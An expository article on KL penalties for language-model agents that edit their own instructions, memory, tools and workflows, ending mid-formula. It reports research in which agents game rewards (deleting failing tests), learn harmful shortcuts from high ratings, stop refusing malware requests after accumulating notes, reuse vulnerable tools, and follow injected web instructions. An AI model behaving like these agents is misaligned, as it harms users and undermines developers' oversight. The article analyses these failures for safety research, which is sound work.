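# KL penalties on language-model agents that write their own prompts, memory and tools

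## KL penalties and agents that write their own context

A KL penalty is a term in a language model's training objective that keeps the model close to a second, fixed model. Both models receive the same text, and the trained model loses reward as the difference between their predicted probabilities for what comes next grows. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of this difference. According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, part of a course on training language models, researchers used KL penalties on dialogue agents as early as 2017. The penalties later became a common part of training chatbots on human feedback.

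A chatbot of that kind mostly read prompts that people had written. But a language-model agent runs commands, keeps notes and sometimes edits its own instructions, so some of the text that both models read comes from the model under training.

### Language models and imperfect rewards

A language model takes in text and returns a probability distribution over the next token, which is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. The text it takes in, called its context, consists of instructions, notes, tool output and the conversation so far. To produce more than one token, software samples a token from the distribution, appends it to the context and runs the model again. The distribution depends on the context and on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so changing either can change what the model does.

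A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens. For an agent, treating a whole command as one action is often more convenient. The scaffold, which is the software around the model, carries out each command and adds the result to the context. In Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a commercial coding agent, the probability of each action depends on the task prompt and on every earlier action and its result.

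Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights so that outputs with high reward become more probable. Developers compute the reward with a second model that imitates human ratings, or with a program such as a test suite, and either one measures only part of what they want. A coding agent rewarded when all tests pass can get the reward by deleting a failing test. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) collects real cases of this problem, including a simulated humanoid that developed a crazy gait when rewarded for walking. It also describes an experiment by Gao and others, who built a "real" reward and a simpler proxy that nearly agreed with it on the original model's behavior. As optimizing the proxy moved the model away from its starting point, the real reward rose and then fell, roughly tracing a parabola.

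### Measuring the distance from a reference

The fixed model in the comparison is the reference policy. It is usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, the KL divergence from P to Q is the expected log-ratio of their probabilities, averaged over samples from P:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

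Take a coding agent that faces a failing test and has two options, to repair the code or to delete the test. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. The trained agent gives each 0.5. Then

KL = 0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.99) + 0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.01) ≈ −0.34 + 1.96 ≈ 1.61 nats.

If the reference had given deletion a probability of one in a million, the same agent would be about 6.2 nats away from it. The plain difference between the agent's and the reference's probability of deletion would barely change, rising from 0.49 to 0.50. Cohen and colleagues prefer KL for safety because it is high when an action is very unlikely under the reference and fairly likely under the agent, even where other measures of distance stay small. If the reference gives an action probability zero and the agent ever takes it, the divergence is infinite.

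The direction of the KL divergence also matters. Because the samples come from the agent, the divergence grows when the agent does things the reference would not. If the reference deletes 1% of the time, an agent that never deletes but otherwise matches it has a divergence of only ln(1 / 0.99), about 0.01 nats.

Computing this sum over every possible answer of several hundred tokens is infeasible, so training software estimates it. In Lambert's sample code, the trained model generates a sequence, and both models assign log-probabilities to its tokens. The program adds up each model's log-probabilities and subtracts one total from the other. A single estimate can be negative, but the average over many samples approaches the true divergence.

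### Reward minus β times KL

The penalized objective combines the two quantities:

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is a response sampled from the trained policy π, r is the reward and π₀ is the reference policy. The coefficient β sets how much reward the model must gain to justify one more nat of divergence. For agents that act over many steps, Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues (2020), in *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, write the penalty as a sum with one KL term per step. In their basic version, both policies condition on the same history of states and actions.

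This objective has an exact solution. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

so training starts from the reference's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. Suppose one response has a probability of one in a million under the reference and earns 1 more unit of reward than every alternative. With β = 0.2 the factor is e⁵, about 148, and the response stays very rare, at roughly 0.015%. With β = 0.1 it reaches about 2%. With β = 0.05 it reaches 99.8%. The penalty therefore makes behavior that the reference finds very unlikely expensive, and whether the behavior remains rare depends on how much reward it brings and on the price.

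Some developers have let the penalty coefficient β vary. Lambert recounts that in the first work to train language models on human preferences this way, the researchers set a target for the divergence and let a controller adjust β. The controller raised β by up to 2% per update when the measured divergence was above the target and lowered it by up to the same amount when it was below, so a low measurement loosened the penalty. Developers later returned to a small fixed β.

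A related proposal, Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, replaces the penalty with a hard cap on each action's probability. It starts from a trusted base distribution over actions, such as the distribution of actions a human might take. It ranks the actions by expected utility and samples at random from the top fraction q of the distribution, instead of taking the single best action. No action can become more than 1/q times as probable as it was under the base distribution, so for any nonnegative cost function, the expected cost is at most 1/q times the base distribution's. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, puts this limit at 10 times the base cost for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. A disaster that happens once in a million draws from the base distribution would therefore happen at most once in 100,000 draws from a 0.1-quantilizer.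 A KL penalty doesn't cap each action's probability this way, because it penalizes an average of log-ratios.

MIRI also answers an objection relevant to agents that build things: an agent satisfied with good results might build a second agent that maximizes. A quantilizer avoids this if its base distribution makes handing over to a maximizer very unlikely. MIRI acknowledges this dependence on the base distribution, and a KL penalty depends on its reference policy in a similar way. MIRI adds that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

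### What agents now write for themselves

The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent at a given moment as having three parts: its assets (memory, skills, tools and context), its architecture (the scaffold and workflow) and its model parameters. Experience can change any of these. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty updates the parameters, while an agent can change its assets by saving a file. The survey finds that current products favor assets people can inspect and scaffolds they can edit. Agent-written context is text that the agent produced earlier and later receives as input.

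The most direct way for an agent to write its own context is to edit its instructions. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people host themselves, and much of its character comes from a file named SOUL.md. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a research group's guide to running such agents, describes the file as the agent's identity, covering personality, values and communication style, and notes that the agent reads it at the start of every session. According to OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide*, the software inserts the file into normal sessions. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* tells the agent that "This file is yours to evolve" and asks it to tell the user about any change. The file that the agent may edit also contains its rules on boundaries, such as not leaking private information into shared spaces.

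Memory is now an ordinary product feature. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto memory" feature, on by default in local sessions, in which the model writes notes for its own later use. The notes record the user's role and preferences, corrections the user has made, ongoing work, and where to find outside information. At the start of every conversation, the software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, MEMORY.md, whichever limit comes first. The model opens more detailed files when it needs them. Users can read, edit or delete all the notes. The documentation describes Claude as treating both these notes and the instruction files people write as "context, not enforced configuration", and recommends a separate mechanism for users who need to be certain an action is blocked.

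Summaries serve a similar purpose within a single task. A long coding session can exceed the amount of text a model accepts, so Composer 2, Cursor's production model, summarizes its progress and continues from the summary, several times over on hard problems. Cursor applies the final reward of an attempt to every token the model produced, including the summaries, so training reinforces summaries that led to good outcomes. The same training run uses a KL term for regularization, but Cursor does not specify which policy serves as the reference, so it is unclear how much the penalty constrains the summaries.

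Tool code affects the context indirectly, through its output. In *Live-SWE-agent*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that starts with little more than a command line and writes its own tools as scripts while it works on a problem. After each step, the agent receives a short prompt to consider whether a new or revised tool would help. One script edited files and printed a warning when the text to be replaced was missing, whereas the standard command *sed* gives no warning. Another, written for one particular bug, displayed library records in the MARC format, some of them binary files, as readable text. In both cases the agent wrote the code and read its output before choosing the next action. The model did not sample the tool's output, but its earlier choices determined what that output would contain and leave out.

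Lambert reports that many recent training recipes, including those for the models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, set the KL penalty to zero. The difficulty described next applies to systems that still use one.

Suppose an agent notes that a project's tests need a local database, and from then on starts the database before testing. The reference policy would probably do the same given that note, so the measured divergence stays low. Developers would want this, because the agent has learned a fact and acted on it. Now suppose the agent writes that the practice in this project is to delete failing tests. Given this note, the reference policy may assign deletion almost the same high probability as the agent does. The log-ratio would then be close to zero, and the agent could delete tests with almost no penalty. The divergence could still be large if the reference were instead given the approved context,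 meaning the prompt and notes that the developers reviewed before the agent changed anything.

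## Which context the reference policy is given

Whether a KL penalty registers the effect of a note about deleting failing tests depends on which context the reference policy reads. Write x for the task, m for the prompt and notes as they stand after the agent's changes, and m₀ for the approved context. As before, π is the agent's policy and π₀ is the reference policy. The same-context divergence gives both models the agent's version:

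D_same = KL( π(· | m, x) ‖ π₀(· | m, x) )

The fixed-context divergence leaves the agent's context alone and returns the reference to the approved one:

D_fixed = KL( π(· | m, x) ‖ π₀(· | m₀, x) )

Both quantities take the note as given and leave out any divergence the agent built up while writing it.

Standard penalties, including the one in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, use the same-context divergence. This is a natural choice when a person wrote the prompt, but it matters more for agents that learn by adding to their prompts. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for web agents that learn skills while their environment changes, allows the reference to be a prior that already includes "prompt-level learned workflows". If the reference includes these workflows, it changes whenever the agent stores a new one, and the penalty discourages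 the agent from departing from what it has just learned.

The idea of giving the two policies different information predates language-model agents. In *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL*, Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019) trained simulated bodies and maze-running agents with a KL penalty toward a "default policy", from which they hid part of the agent's history, such as the goal. Without this restriction, the default policy could have become a copy of the agent's policy. The parallel is only partial, because their default policy learned from the agent during training, whereas π₀ has fixed weights. But a fixed reference that reads the agent's notes can also end up close to the agent.

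### The movement of the reference

For any single response y, the log-ratio inside the fixed-context divergence splits into two parts:

ln[ π(y | m, x) / π₀(y | m₀, x) ] = ln[ π(y | m, x) / π₀(y | m, x) ] + ln[ π₀(y | m, x) / π₀(y | m₀, x) ]

The probability π₀(y | m, x) appears once in a denominator and once in a numerator, so it cancels. Averaging over the responses that the agent samples with its note in context gives

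D_fixed = D_same + E[ ln( π₀(y | m, x) / π₀(y | m₀, x) ) ], with y sampled from π(· | m, x).

The last term, the movement of the reference, measures how much adding the note to the reference's context raises the probability it assigns to the agent's responses. A same-context penalty omits this term. Estimating it requires little extra work because the software already scores each sampled response with both the agent and the reference, and would only need to score it once more with the reference in the approved context.

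With frozen weights, π and π₀ are the same function. The same-context divergence is then exactly zero for every note, however extreme, and the identity reduces to

D_fixed = KL( π₀(· | m, x) ‖ π₀(· | m₀, x) ).

This is the divergence between a model with the note and the same model without it. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) uses this kind of quantity as a distance between two prompts. It estimates the distance by sampling documents under one prompt and averaging the difference between their log-probabilities under the two prompts.

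Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reflection to Co-Evolution*, measured a similar quantity for notes that an agent had written about its own past decisions. They ran a frozen model on each past decision with and without the new note, keeping the rest of the context the same. They then compared the two sets of probabilities for the next action's verb using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL that cannot exceed one bit. Most of the 2,785 candidate notes from ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, barely changed the probabilities, but a small number changed them strongly. The measurement covered only the first token of each action, so it could miss a note that changed which object the agent picked up.

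Some work on frozen agents treats the frozen model as a substitute for a KL penalty. In the Youtu-Agent Team's *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025), a model compares several of its attempts at a problem and writes the lessons into a library that it reads on later problems. The team compares the stability the frozen model provides to the KL constraint in GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that updates weights. *Experience as a Compass* (2026) describes a similar library for a system that coordinates several agents. It writes the new policy as the base policy multiplied by exp(f), where f is the log-ratio the library introduces, and calls the frozen model an "implicit KL anchor".

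The formula doesn't limit how much the policy can change. Any two distributions that give positive probability to the same responses fit it, because f can be the logarithm of their ratio. Apart from a normalizing constant, the average of f under the new policy equals how far the reference has moved, and nothing in the setup keeps that average small. *Experience as a Compass* also argues that the new policy only produces responses to which the original gives positive probability (the original's support). Language models normally give every token some positive probability, so this excludes very little. Frozen weights do ensure that removing the library restores the original behavior, which a KL penalty on weight updates does not ensure.

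### A support agent that gives refunds

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 rounds of conversation between customers and a service agent with a memory. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. According to the researchers' logs, it then adopted a rule of thumb linking refunds to high ratings, and its safety on test queries collapsed at round 60.

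An invented example with the same motif shows what each divergence would record. Under the approved context, a support agent grants refunds that nobody requested in 1% of cases. Its notes then come to say that refunds earn good ratings, and it grants them in 60% of cases. The weights have not changed, so the reference with the same notes also grants them in 60% of cases, and

D_same = 0.6 · ln(0.6 / 0.6) + 0.4 · ln(0.4 / 0.4) = 0.

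With the reference in the approved context,

D_fixed = 0.6 · ln(0.6 / 0.01) + 0.4 · ln(0.4 / 0.99) ≈ 2.46 − 0.36 ≈ 2.09 nats per case.

The change in the reference policy accounts for all 2.09 nats. The same change would be about 0.36 bits on Yin and colleagues' measure, three times the higher of the two thresholds they used to discard notes with too little effect.

The calculation treats a response as one of two outcomes, refund or no refund. The full divergence also includes any differences in wording within each outcome, so it is at least 2.09 nats. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a divergence similarly, separating the total probability of a correct answer from the distributions among correct and among incorrect answers.

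The full divergence is also a sum over tokens. *Prompt Baking* (2024), which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it would with one, writes out this sum for a prompted and an unprompted model. At each token, both models condition on the same earlier part of the response. Once the support agent has written that it is issuing a refund, the reference conditions on those words too, even in the approved context, and will probably predict the rest of the message much as the agent does. Most of the 2.09 nats would therefore come from the few tokens that commit the agent to the refund.

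Differences in wording can still make up much of the measured divergence. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) examines the divergence between a model given extra material, such as a worked solution, and one without it. Punctuation, the word "the", and words that open a reasoning step, such as "So" and "Let", often made large contributions. A large fixed-context divergence may therefore reflect a change in style as well as in what the agent decides.

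### Three claims about what has stayed the same

"The model hasn't changed" can mean any of three things:

- **The policy as a function is unchanged.** For every context, the agent and the reference give the same probabilities. Frozen weights guarantee this.
- **Behavior in the current context is unchanged.** With its notes, the agent acts as the reference does under the approved context. The fixed-context divergence is zero exactly when this holds.
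- **Behavior in the approved context is unchanged.** If someone deleted the notes and restored the approved prompt, the agent would act as the reference does there. Testing this requires running the agent in the approved context.

By itself, a same-context divergence of zero establishes none of these claims, only that the two functions agree in the measured context. The rows below extend the refund example to agents with retrained weights, to show how some of the claims can hold while others fail. In each row, the reference grants unrequested refunds in 60% of cases with the note and 1% without it. The divergences are in nats and apply to the agent with the note in context.

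| Invented agent | Refunds with note | Refunds without note | Same-context divergence | Movement of the reference | Fixed-context divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | 60% | 1% | 0 | 2.09 | 2.09 |
| Trained to disregard the note | 1% | 1% | 0.86 | −0.86 | 0 |
| Trained to refund without the note | 60% | 60% | 0 | 2.09 | 2.09 |

The movement of the reference can be negative, as it is for the agent trained to disregard the note. The note makes refusing a refund less probable under the reference, and this agent nearly always refuses. In this example, the term is negative whenever the agent grants refunds in fewer than about 18% of cases. Although the agent behaves exactly as the developers approved, its same-context penalty is 0.86 nats per case. This penalty would push the agent toward following the note unless granting refunds lowered the reward enough to prevent it.

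With the note present, both divergences are the same for the frozen agent as for the agent trained to refund without the note, so a developer could not use them to tell the two agents apart. But deleting the note fixes only the frozen agent.

In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) changed a small model's behavior first through its context and then through its weights. The model wrote lessons from its own attempts at Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. It solved 9.4% of test puzzles with no lessons in context and 48.4% with the best-scoring set, without any weight updates. The policy as a function was unchanged, so deleting the lessons would have restored the original behavior. The researchers then trained the model, without the lessons in context, to match a frozen copy that could read them. Afterwards it solved 53.9% of puzzles with no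 lessons in context, so deleting them would no longer have restored the original behavior. Its score on an unrelated test of following instructions fell only slightly, from 82.8% to 82.4%.

This training method, context distillation, minimizes a divergence between two models, only one of which is given the added text. In *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), the two models start with identical parameters, so at first the divergence comes only from their different inputs. Ye and colleagues describe a version with shared weights, in which "the divergence arises solely from the input". They sample from the model without the lessons, whereas the fixed-context divergence is computed on samples from the agent with its note. Reversing the direction in this way would give 0.86 nats instead of 2.09 for the refund note.

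Shao and colleagues gave seven models hand-written records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, then posed a new query. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time chose actions that had earned good feedback but harmed users or the business. None of the models acted unsafely without records in context, so testing without records would have missed this behavior.

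A small fixed-context divergence limits how far current behavior can be from approved behavior. By Pinsker's inequality, which uses KL to bound differences in probability, a fixed-context divergence of 0.02 nats means the chance of a refund is within 10 percentage points of its approved value. In the refund example, that chance differed by 59 points even though the same-context divergence was zero.

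### A customer's address and a refund rule

Suppose the support agent with frozen weights instead saves a note with a customer's address, and later writes that address on a shipping label. The same-context divergence is again zero. The approved context doesn't contain the address, so under it the reference policy might give the address a probability of one in a million. If the agent always writes the address, the fixed-context divergence is ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats, which is more than six times the divergence for the refund rule, even though the address is harmless.

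The three claims don't distinguish the two notes either, because each note leaves the function unchanged, changes behavior in the current context, and can be deleted to restore the original behavior. A result from Galashov and colleagues explains why the fixed-context divergence penalizes both. When some of the agent's information is hidden from the reference policy, the KL penalty is on average at least as large as the mutual information between the hidden part and the agent's action, which measures how strongly one depends on the other. The same inequality applies to notes that the reference cannot read, so the penalty applies to any influence they have on the agent, including influence that developers want.

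Measuring the divergence over one decision gives a more useful comparison. If the address note leaves the refund rate at 1%, its fixed-context divergence over refund and no refund is zero, while the rule's is still 2.09 nats. But developers must know in advance which decisions matter and which direction of change is good, because a note can strengthen mistakes as easily as successes. When Yin and colleagues kept every note with a large enough effect, their agent completed 74.9% of ALFWorld tasks. When they also required each note to favor an action that had worked or discourage one that had failed, it completed 96.3%.

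Agents sometimes treat a recorded fact as a rule. In one case from *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for harmful changes in agents' memories, an agent remembers giving full refunds for lost packages and extends the practice to customers who signed for their goods. The memories may be accurate, but the agent misapplies them. Shao and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling models that their memories were "for reference only" and that they had to decide independently. The average rate of unsafe responses fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

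## Behavior that changes while the weights stay frozen

An agent with frozen weights is the simplest case of behavior that changes without any measured divergence. Its same-context divergence is zero because the weights are frozen, though the experiments below did not measure it. They recorded how often an agent solved a problem, refused a request or made a bad decision, usually with and without the added context. Those rates allow a rough estimate of the fixed-context divergence, like the 2.09 nats in the refund example.

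### Learning from scored attempts

*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* replaces the weight update in GRPO with edits to a library of lessons. In ordinary GRPO, a program scores several attempts at each problem, and the algorithm makes the attempts that beat their group's average more probable. Training-Free GRPO also begins with a group of scored attempts, and then proceeds differently:

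1. The model summarizes each of its attempts.
2. It reads the summaries alongside the current library, explains why some attempts succeeded and others failed, and writes a short lesson. It skips groups that have no clear winners and losers.
3. After a batch of problems, the model reads all the new lessons and decides what to do with the library. It can add a lesson, delete one, modify one or leave the library as it is.
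4. The software places the edited library in the model's context for the next batch.

The main experiment used DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a 671-billion-parameter model, and 100 mathematics problems with five attempts at each. The model went through the problems three times and edited the library once per pass, which cost about $18 in total. The team then tested the agent on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. With a tool for running code, its average accuracy over 32 runs rose from 67.9% to 73.3% on the 2025 competition and from 80.0% to 82.7% on the 2024 one. The 2025 competition has 30 problems, so the agent solved about 1.6 more per run on average. Without the code tool, its accuracy on the 2025 problems rose by only 1.1 percentage points.

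As a control, the team asked the same model to write an equal number of lessons without attempting any problems first. With those lessons in context, the agent scored 67.3% on the 2025 problems, slightly below its score with no lessons at all, so adding advice to the context doesn't alone explain the gain. Two weaker versions of the method scored between the control and the full method. An agent that never saw the correct answers while learning reached 68.9%, and one that made a single attempt at each problem reached 69.3%. Most of the improvement seems to have come from comparing several attempts and knowing which were right.

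The lessons did not always help. On a sample of 51 web-search questions, the smaller model QwQ-32B answered 27.5% correctly without a library and 25.5% with one, a difference of one question.

### Does a frozen model act like a KL constraint?

Training-Free GRPO describes the frozen model's stability as "analogous to the KL-divergence constraint in GRPO". But a KL penalty grows as the policy moves further from the reference model, and Training-Free GRPO has no such penalty. When the model edits its library, keeping a lesson that would overturn its behavior is penalized no more than keeping one that would barely affect it. The reported accuracy scores and tool-call counts don't measure how far the agent's distribution moved.

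*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* offers evidence that a frozen model can perform well across different kinds of task. Models fine-tuned for one kind often did poorly on another. ReTool, a model trained on mathematics, answered 18.3% of questions on a web-search benchmark, compared with 31.9% for the model it was built from. The frozen DeepSeek model did well on both kinds of task because it used one library of lessons for mathematics and another for web search. This is a practical advantage, but it doesn't show how much a loaded library changes the agent's behavior on unrelated requests. Testing that would require loading lessons from one kind of work and then asking for something quite different.

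### Coding notes and requests for malware

Shao and colleagues tested SE-Agent, a coding agent that distills strategies from its past attempts. It ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B with frozen weights. The agent worked through 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software-repair tasks, in three rounds. The researchers then put its accumulated strategies and memories into the context and gave the model RedCode-Gen's 160 requests to write malicious code.

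The model refused 99.4% of the requests (all but one) without the notes and 54.4% with them. The attack success rate, the share of requests for which a judge model found that it had produced working malicious code, rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining 25% of responses with the notes were neither refusals nor successful attacks. The judge's scale had intermediate scores for code that was irrelevant, incomplete or otherwise short of the request.

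If each response counts only as a refusal or a non-refusal, these rates correspond to a fixed-context divergence of about 1.6 nats per request. This estimate is rough because it depends heavily on how rare non-refusals are without the notes, and the researchers saw only one such response. If the true rate were 0.1%, the estimate would be about 2.5 nats. The researchers also sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, so a modest change in the model's underlying probabilities can produce a large change in how often it refuses. A training system that computes KL from the unmodified probabilities might find a smaller divergence on the decision to refuse.

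The cause of the fall in refusals is less clear. Before the agent accumulated notes, its prompt only described it as a helpful coding assistant. The later prompt kept this sentence and added an instruction that the model could learn from earlier successful software tasks, followed by the strategies, the memories and the request. The two conditions differ in the content of the notes, in how much coding text comes before the request, and in whether the prompt encourages the model to draw on past successes. Comparing them can't separate these effects. That would require a third condition with the same instruction and an equal amount of neutral coding text.

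The right remedy depends on the cause. If particular strategies in the notes weakened the refusals, developers could screen the notes. If any long stretch of coding text has this effect, screening would help little, and a manual written by the developers might do the same damage. The instruction given with the memories also seems to matter. When Shao and colleagues told the agent to treat its memories as references only, attack success fell to 13.1% and refusals rose to 66.9%, recovering 12.5 of the 45 percentage points lost.

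The KL measurements don't depend on the cause. The same-context divergence is zero under each explanation, and the fixed-context divergence includes all three effects. The result is also evidence against treating frozen weights as a KL constraint, because nearly half of SE-Agent's refusals disappeared even though its weights were frozen, as they were in Training-Free GRPO.

### Memories of what earned high ratings

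The same researchers also tested AgentNet, a system that stores past successes and failures and retrieves relevant ones for new tasks. Leading models given such records often took actions that had earned good feedback but harmed someone. The details of the setup affect how far this result applies to agents that write their own context.

In the main version of the test, which Shao and colleagues call "static", each model received six hand-written cases, three successful and three unsuccessful. The customer-service prompt also gave each action's historical success rate and defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90. In a medical case, the user had been shot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. The test shows how models respond to a memory that favors a bad shortcut, but not how often an agent would produce such a memory. The definition of success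 in the developers' prompt may also have pushed the models toward the shortcut.

The "dynamic" version, in which safety collapsed around round 60, is closer to the case at issue because the agent's memory held its own actions and the ratings they received. However, the feedback came from a simulated customer. The published evaluator prompt for this setting describes a customer who gives a high rating only if the representative lies about a drone. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' account of the logs, in which a refund earned the high rating, though they may have used different prompts for different scenarios. In either case, a customer who rewards bad conduct makes a harmful lesson more likely than ordinary feedback would.

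In a February 2026 follow-up, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues repeated the memory tests on 11 newer models, using 40 cases in the same four areas. The averages below are calculated from their results for individual models.

| Area | Unsafe responses without memories, average | Unsafe responses with memories, average | Range across models with memories |
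|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 0–100% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 0–100% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 0–100% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 0–60% |

In customer service, the memories make a large difference. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 0% unsafe responses without them to 100% with them. In sales, the memories explain less, because most models already behaved badly without them. The earlier study, however, reported no unsafe responses without memories. Part of the disagreement may come from that study's judge, which had to decide whether memory had led the agent into an inappropriate decision, a question that makes little sense when there is no memory.

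It is also unclear who wrote the memories in the follow-up. Liu and colleagues say the agent filled its own memory with successful cases, but they also describe 40 designed cases that each came with a list of experiences, which resembles the earlier static test. Until this is settled, the table is better evidence that a frozen model's behavior can change a great deal when its context changes than that agents cause such changes themselves.

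The one exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave no unsafe responses in any area, with or without memories. A safety prompt affected the other models differently. It reduced GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe responses from 100% to zero in sales but left it at 100% in customer service. Two models gave more unsafe responses in sales with the prompt.

### Tools that carry an old mistake forward

An agent that makes a mistake when writing a tool can repeat it every time it calls the tool. Shao and colleagues tested this with 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as extracting the files from an archive, and gave the agent a reason to write a reusable tool. The second was similar but could be dangerous. For example, the second archive might contain a file path crafted to make a careless extraction tool write outside the intended folder.

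According to the study's introduction, agents created and reused tools with potential vulnerabilities in over 76% of cases. The detailed results are lower, with unsafe rates ranging from 56% to 76% across eight models and averaging 65.5%. In roughly half of the unsafe cases, the tool itself was vulnerable. In the rest, the agent used a sound tool unsafely, typically by leaving out a security check. With only 25 pairs, each accounts for four percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

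Liu and colleagues found unsafe reuse in 24% to 56% of cases for the newer models, and in none before the agents could create tools. The earlier rate had to be zero, because they count a case as unsafe only if the agent reuses a stored tool and causes harm. An agent with no stored tools might still write equally careless code from scratch each time. A fairer baseline would give agents the second task alone and count every unsafe result.

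The fixed-context divergence can also miss harm caused by a tool. Suppose a model usually writes an extraction tool without checking the file paths. The reference in the approved context would write the same careless code, so the divergence would be small with either choice of context. When the agent later calls the tool, it may need to write only a tool name and a file name, neither of which looks unusual, because the harm comes from the code that the scaffold runs.

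A tool that works for one task can fail when the agent reuses it for another. In one example from Shao and colleagues, an agent wrote a tool to remove a fixed list of personal details, such as names and phone numbers, from customer data. The agent later used the tool on medical records, where it left in ages and postal codes that together could identify patients. The tool had not changed between the two tasks, so checking it only when the agent created it might not have revealed the problem.

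Both studies also gave agents public software projects into which the researchers had inserted malicious code. This tests how agents handle outside code rather than tools they wrote themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 adopted the malicious project in 86.2% of cases without a safety reminder and in 3.1% with one. A calculation like the earlier one gives a divergence of about 1.8 nats between its behavior with the reminder and without it, somewhat more than the 1.6 nats for SE-Agent's notes. A developer can't tell from the size of a divergence whether added text has made an agent safer or more dangerous.

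### Changing the workflow around the model

An agent system can change its scaffold's basic procedure as well as its notes and tools. The procedure determines how many times the scaffold calls the model, what each call receives and how the scaffold combines the answers. AFlow searches for better procedures by representing a workflow as code, trying variations and keeping those that perform well.

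Shao and colleagues used AFlow to improve a workflow that solves programming problems with Qwen2.5-72B. The starting workflow called the model once and returned its answer. After 20 rounds of search, the best workflow generated three solutions and used another step to choose among them. On RedCode-Gen, the refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6% and attack success rose from 54.4% to 83.1%, even though nothing about the new workflow looks dangerous.

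The researchers traced the problem to the selection step, which favored more detailed solutions. In one case, it selected a program that fully communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed a message to simulate doing so.

If each answer independently had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the selector returned a refusal only when all three answers were refusals, selection alone would lower the refusal rate to 0.363³, or about 4.8%. The observed rate of 5.6% is close to this, which suggests that selection may explain much of the drop. But the researchers again sampled at a temperature of 0.1, so repeated answers to the same request would often be alike. Selecting among similar answers should reduce refusals less, so other parts of the optimized workflow may have contributed.

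This kind of change is also hard to measure with the fixed-context divergence. If the three generating calls receive the same prompt as in the approved workflow, each has a fixed-context divergence of zero. The selection call has no counterpart in the approved workflow, so there is no approved context to give the reference. A developer would have to compare the final answers of the two workflows. If the selector returns one of three independent answers unchanged, no answer can become more than three times as probable as it was with one call, so the divergence between the final answers is at most ln 3, about 1.1 nats. The observed change in refusals alone corresponds to a divergence of at least 0.27 nats.

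AFlow is an external search procedure, and an agent that rewrites its own scaffold as it works would be a more direct example. OpenClaw, the self-hosted agent described earlier, provides some evidence of this. Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents take part in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, for 48 hours. The agents stored what they picked up in several forms, including new notes, edits to their identity and skill files, and changes to Python code. The researchers point out that this variety makes the changes harder to monitor.

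In the narrower safety test that followed, four models received an identity file that one agent had edited, then encountered 30 web pages containing hidden or deceptive instructions. None of the models became easier to attack. Qwen3-32B followed the malicious instructions in 33.3% of cases with the edited file, compared with 53.3% before, while two of the other models improved by a single case. Discussion of safety was common on Moltbook, which may explain the result. The test used only one edited file, so it provides little evidence about repeated rewriting, and it left out the changes to code.

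### Why most notes seem to do little

Most of the 2,785 household-task notes that Yin and colleagues measured barely changed the model's choice of action, so the large changes above don't show that agent-written context is generally unstable.

Part of the reason is that they replayed each note at the decision from which the agent had drawn it. If that decision had gone well, the note often recommended something the model was already likely to do. They also added only one candidate at a time. SE-Agent received a collection of strategies, with an instruction to learn from them, and then faced a completely different kind of request. A collection can therefore have a large effect elsewhere even if a typical note has little effect at the decision it came from.

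A small divergence can also hide an important change in how often an agent takes a rare action. Suppose a note raises the rate of unrequested refunds from 1% to 5%. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions is only about 0.011 bits. Yin and colleagues discarded notes below 0.05 bits if they came from successful decisions and below 0.12 bits if they came from failures. The refund note falls below both thresholds, so their method would discard it as having no useful effect, even though it makes unrequested refunds five times as common. The method is reasonable for choosing helpful memories, which was its purpose, but a developer looking for rare, harmful actions would need a different test.

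They also prove a limit on how much a note can matter at a single decision. If the divergence over complete actions is M bits, then

change in expected return ≤ B · √(2 ln 2 · M)

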